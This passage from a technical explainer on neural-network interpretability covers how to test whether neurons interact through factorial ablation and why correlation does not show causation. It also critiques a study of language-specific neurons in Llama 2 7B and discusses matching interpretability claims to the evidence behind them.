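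| Matched texts | The matched properties, such as topic or length | Everything the researcher did not match |
| Shuffled texts | Each neuron's own range of activity | Any effect of reading the same text |

Comparisons with an untrained network can depend on how its random weights are made. Cui and colleagues made random networks either by adding large noise to a trained network's weights or by shuffling the weights within each layer. In the third block, ordinary CKA distinguished all 50 trained pairs from the shuffled networks but none from the noisy ones. Random networks are still a useful check on high scores. Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that automatic scores for descriptions of a model's features can be high even when the features have random structure.

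Randomising only the read weights is a narrower test of whether two neurons learned to respond to the same thing. If two neurons read the state in the running example with random, normally distributed weights, the typical size (root mean square) of their correlation is 0.75. The correlation observed between a and b is only 0.6, so it is no evidence that they learned to do this.

Before the nonlinearity, the correlation predicted from the read weights and covariance must match the observed correlation exactly, because the covariance formula is an identity, so any mismatch is a calculation error. To predict the correlation after max(0, z), a researcher can simulate normally distributed states with the recorded covariance and pass them through the two neurons. Any difference from the observed correlation then arises because the recorded states are not normally distributed, as in the earlier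 gap between 0.53 for normally distributed inputs and 0.33 for the four texts.

Matching texts fixes part of the state, so it can reverse the sign of a correlation, as partial correlation can. Shuffling pairs a on one text with b on an unrelated text, which removes the whole effect of the shared input. The shuffled pairs show how large a correlation could arise by chance, but a correlation above that level can still come from the shared input alone.

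### Testing for a joint effect

Perturbing one neuron never changes a parallel one, so an interaction between two parallel neurons, a and b, must mean that their effects on something later don't add. The direct test is a factorial ablation, which runs each text four times: with both neurons intact, with only a replaced, with only b replaced, and with both replaced. As for a component and its bypass, the interaction is the sum of the outcome Y with neither replaced and with both replaced, minus the two values of Y with only one replaced.

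The table shows the results of this test on the four texts, with 0 as the replacement. It includes two more parallel neurons, which output s and t.

| Neurons | Correlation | Later component computes | Interaction on texts 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.6 | a + b | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| a and b | 0.6 | a × b | 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| s and t | 0 | s + t | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| s and t | 0 | s × t | 2, −2, −2, 2 |

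Correlation between two neurons does not show whether they interact, and even uncorrelated neurons can interact on every text. An average over texts can also mislead, since the four interactions in the last row average 0. Because the model is deterministic, four runs give the exact interaction for a given text and set of replacements. A researcher needs more texts only to learn how the interaction varies.

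Whether two neurons interact depends on the scale of Y. Suppose each neuron adds 2 to the difference between the logits of two possible answers, which would otherwise be 0. On the logit scale, the interaction is 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. The probability of the favoured answer is 0.982 with both neurons' contributions, 0.881 with either one alone and 0.5 with neither, so on the probability scale the interaction is −0.28. Both results are correct, so a claim about interaction should include the outcome measure. It should also include the replacements used, since taking them from one text or from two can change the result.

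Testing every pair takes a lot of compute because a layer with 3,072 neurons has about 4.7 million pairs, and each requires its own run with both neurons replaced. Researchers could use correlations to choose which pairs to test, but this would miss pairs like s and t. They could also test groups of neurons by replacing one half of a selected set, then the other half, then both.

### Neurons for particular languages

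Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, compare activity with intervention directly. They looked for neurons in Llama 2 7B that matter more for one language than for others. An existing method, LAPE, selects neurons by how often they are active in each language. Le and Li instead trace the model's output backwards to estimate how much each neuron contributed to it, and select neurons whose contributions in the target language are concentrated in a few unusually large values. They then set all the selected neurons to zero and measure accuracy on a multiple-choice test in each language.

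| Neurons set to zero | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| Vietnamese set, chosen by contribution | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |
| Vietnamese set, chosen by activity | 45.5% | 33.8% | 38.3% |
| Random set of the same size | 44.9% | 32.7% | 36.0% |
| Chinese set, chosen by contribution | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| Chinese set, chosen by activity | 45.9% | 34.1% | 37.8% |
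| Random set of the same size | 43.8% | 31.7% | 36.0% |

The Vietnamese results support the distinction between neurons that are active in a language and neurons that are needed for it. Removing the neurons chosen by activity did not harm performance in Vietnamese, while removing those chosen by contribution lowered accuracy by 15 points. But as with the hallucination neurons, the small effect of removing the activity-based set doesn't show that those neurons do nothing, because others may carry the same signal.

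The evidence that the neurons are specific to Vietnamese is weaker. Removing them also lowered the English score by almost 11 points and the Chinese score by 6.5. The tests have four options per question, so guessing gives about 25%, and the Chinese score had little room to fall further. The contrast was clearer when Le and Li removed the same neurons from the chat version of the model. The Vietnamese score fell by 12 points, English by 3 and Chinese by 2.

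The Chinese set doesn't support the claim. Removing it hurt Vietnamese more than Chinese, and removing a random set hurt Chinese more than removing the Chinese set did. Le and Li's measure of language specificity was 0.08 for the Chinese set and 0.15 for the random one, although they write that their method scored higher than both baselines in every setting.

Each experiment removes a whole set of neurons at once, so it can't show whether they interact. The 15-point fall could be the sum of many small effects, or it could depend on removing several neurons that substitute for one another. Removing the two halves of the set separately and then together would begin to distinguish these possibilities.

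### Matching the claim to the evidence

Many questions can be answered without an intervention. A correlation is enough to predict hallucinations from neural activity, to test whether two models respond to the same text in similar ways, or to choose neurons for a later experiment. These uses remain valid when the correlation comes from a common cause, and prediction often depends on such a cause.

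Prediction requires the relevant part of the shared state to keep the same distribution. In the running example, the best linear prediction of b from a is 0.6a. If a new collection of texts raises the variance of t from 1 to 9, the covariance becomes 4 − 9 = −5 and the variance of a becomes 13, so the best prediction is about −0.38a. Neither neuron's weights have changed, but 0.6a now has the wrong sign on average.

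Joshi and colleagues discuss a broader defence of methods that work without a causal account, and attribute it to Neel Nanda and colleagues. On this pragmatic view, researchers should choose measurable tasks that would advance their real goal if solved, and judge methods by their success on those tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that such success supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would pass the same test but fail elsewhere. This reply is strongest for safety, because the test may not include the situations of greatest concern. It is weaker when users can keep checking a tool on the data they care about.

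Joshi and colleagues propose matching each claim to one of three levels in Pearl's account of causation. Recorded activity supports claims about association, such as that a model's tendency to refuse can be read from a certain layer. Interventions support claims about what changing a component does on the tested prompts. Counterfactual claims concern what would have happened on one prompt if a component had been different. They annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence allowed. They compared the usual causal meaning of verbs such as "encodes" with the method used, so the figure partly reflects loose vocabulary.

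They consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too strong for a simple claim about one component. With the weights and the text fixed, a forward pass has no unobserved noise, so rerunning it with a different output for a neuron shows what would have happened. It is harder to justify the meaning given to the neuron, for example by showing that changing its output changed only the model's representation of Vietnamese.

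Lin and Liu want papers to state the assumptions that connect an intervention to a causal claim, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed. Their slogan is "Validation is not identification", meaning that a good score for a proposed mechanism doesn't establish that the mechanism produces the behaviour. Their audit of ten papers found no section devoted to such assumptions. Two people then coded the titles, abstracts and publication details of another 30 papers and also found none, but they couldn't have found a section in the body of a paper this way.
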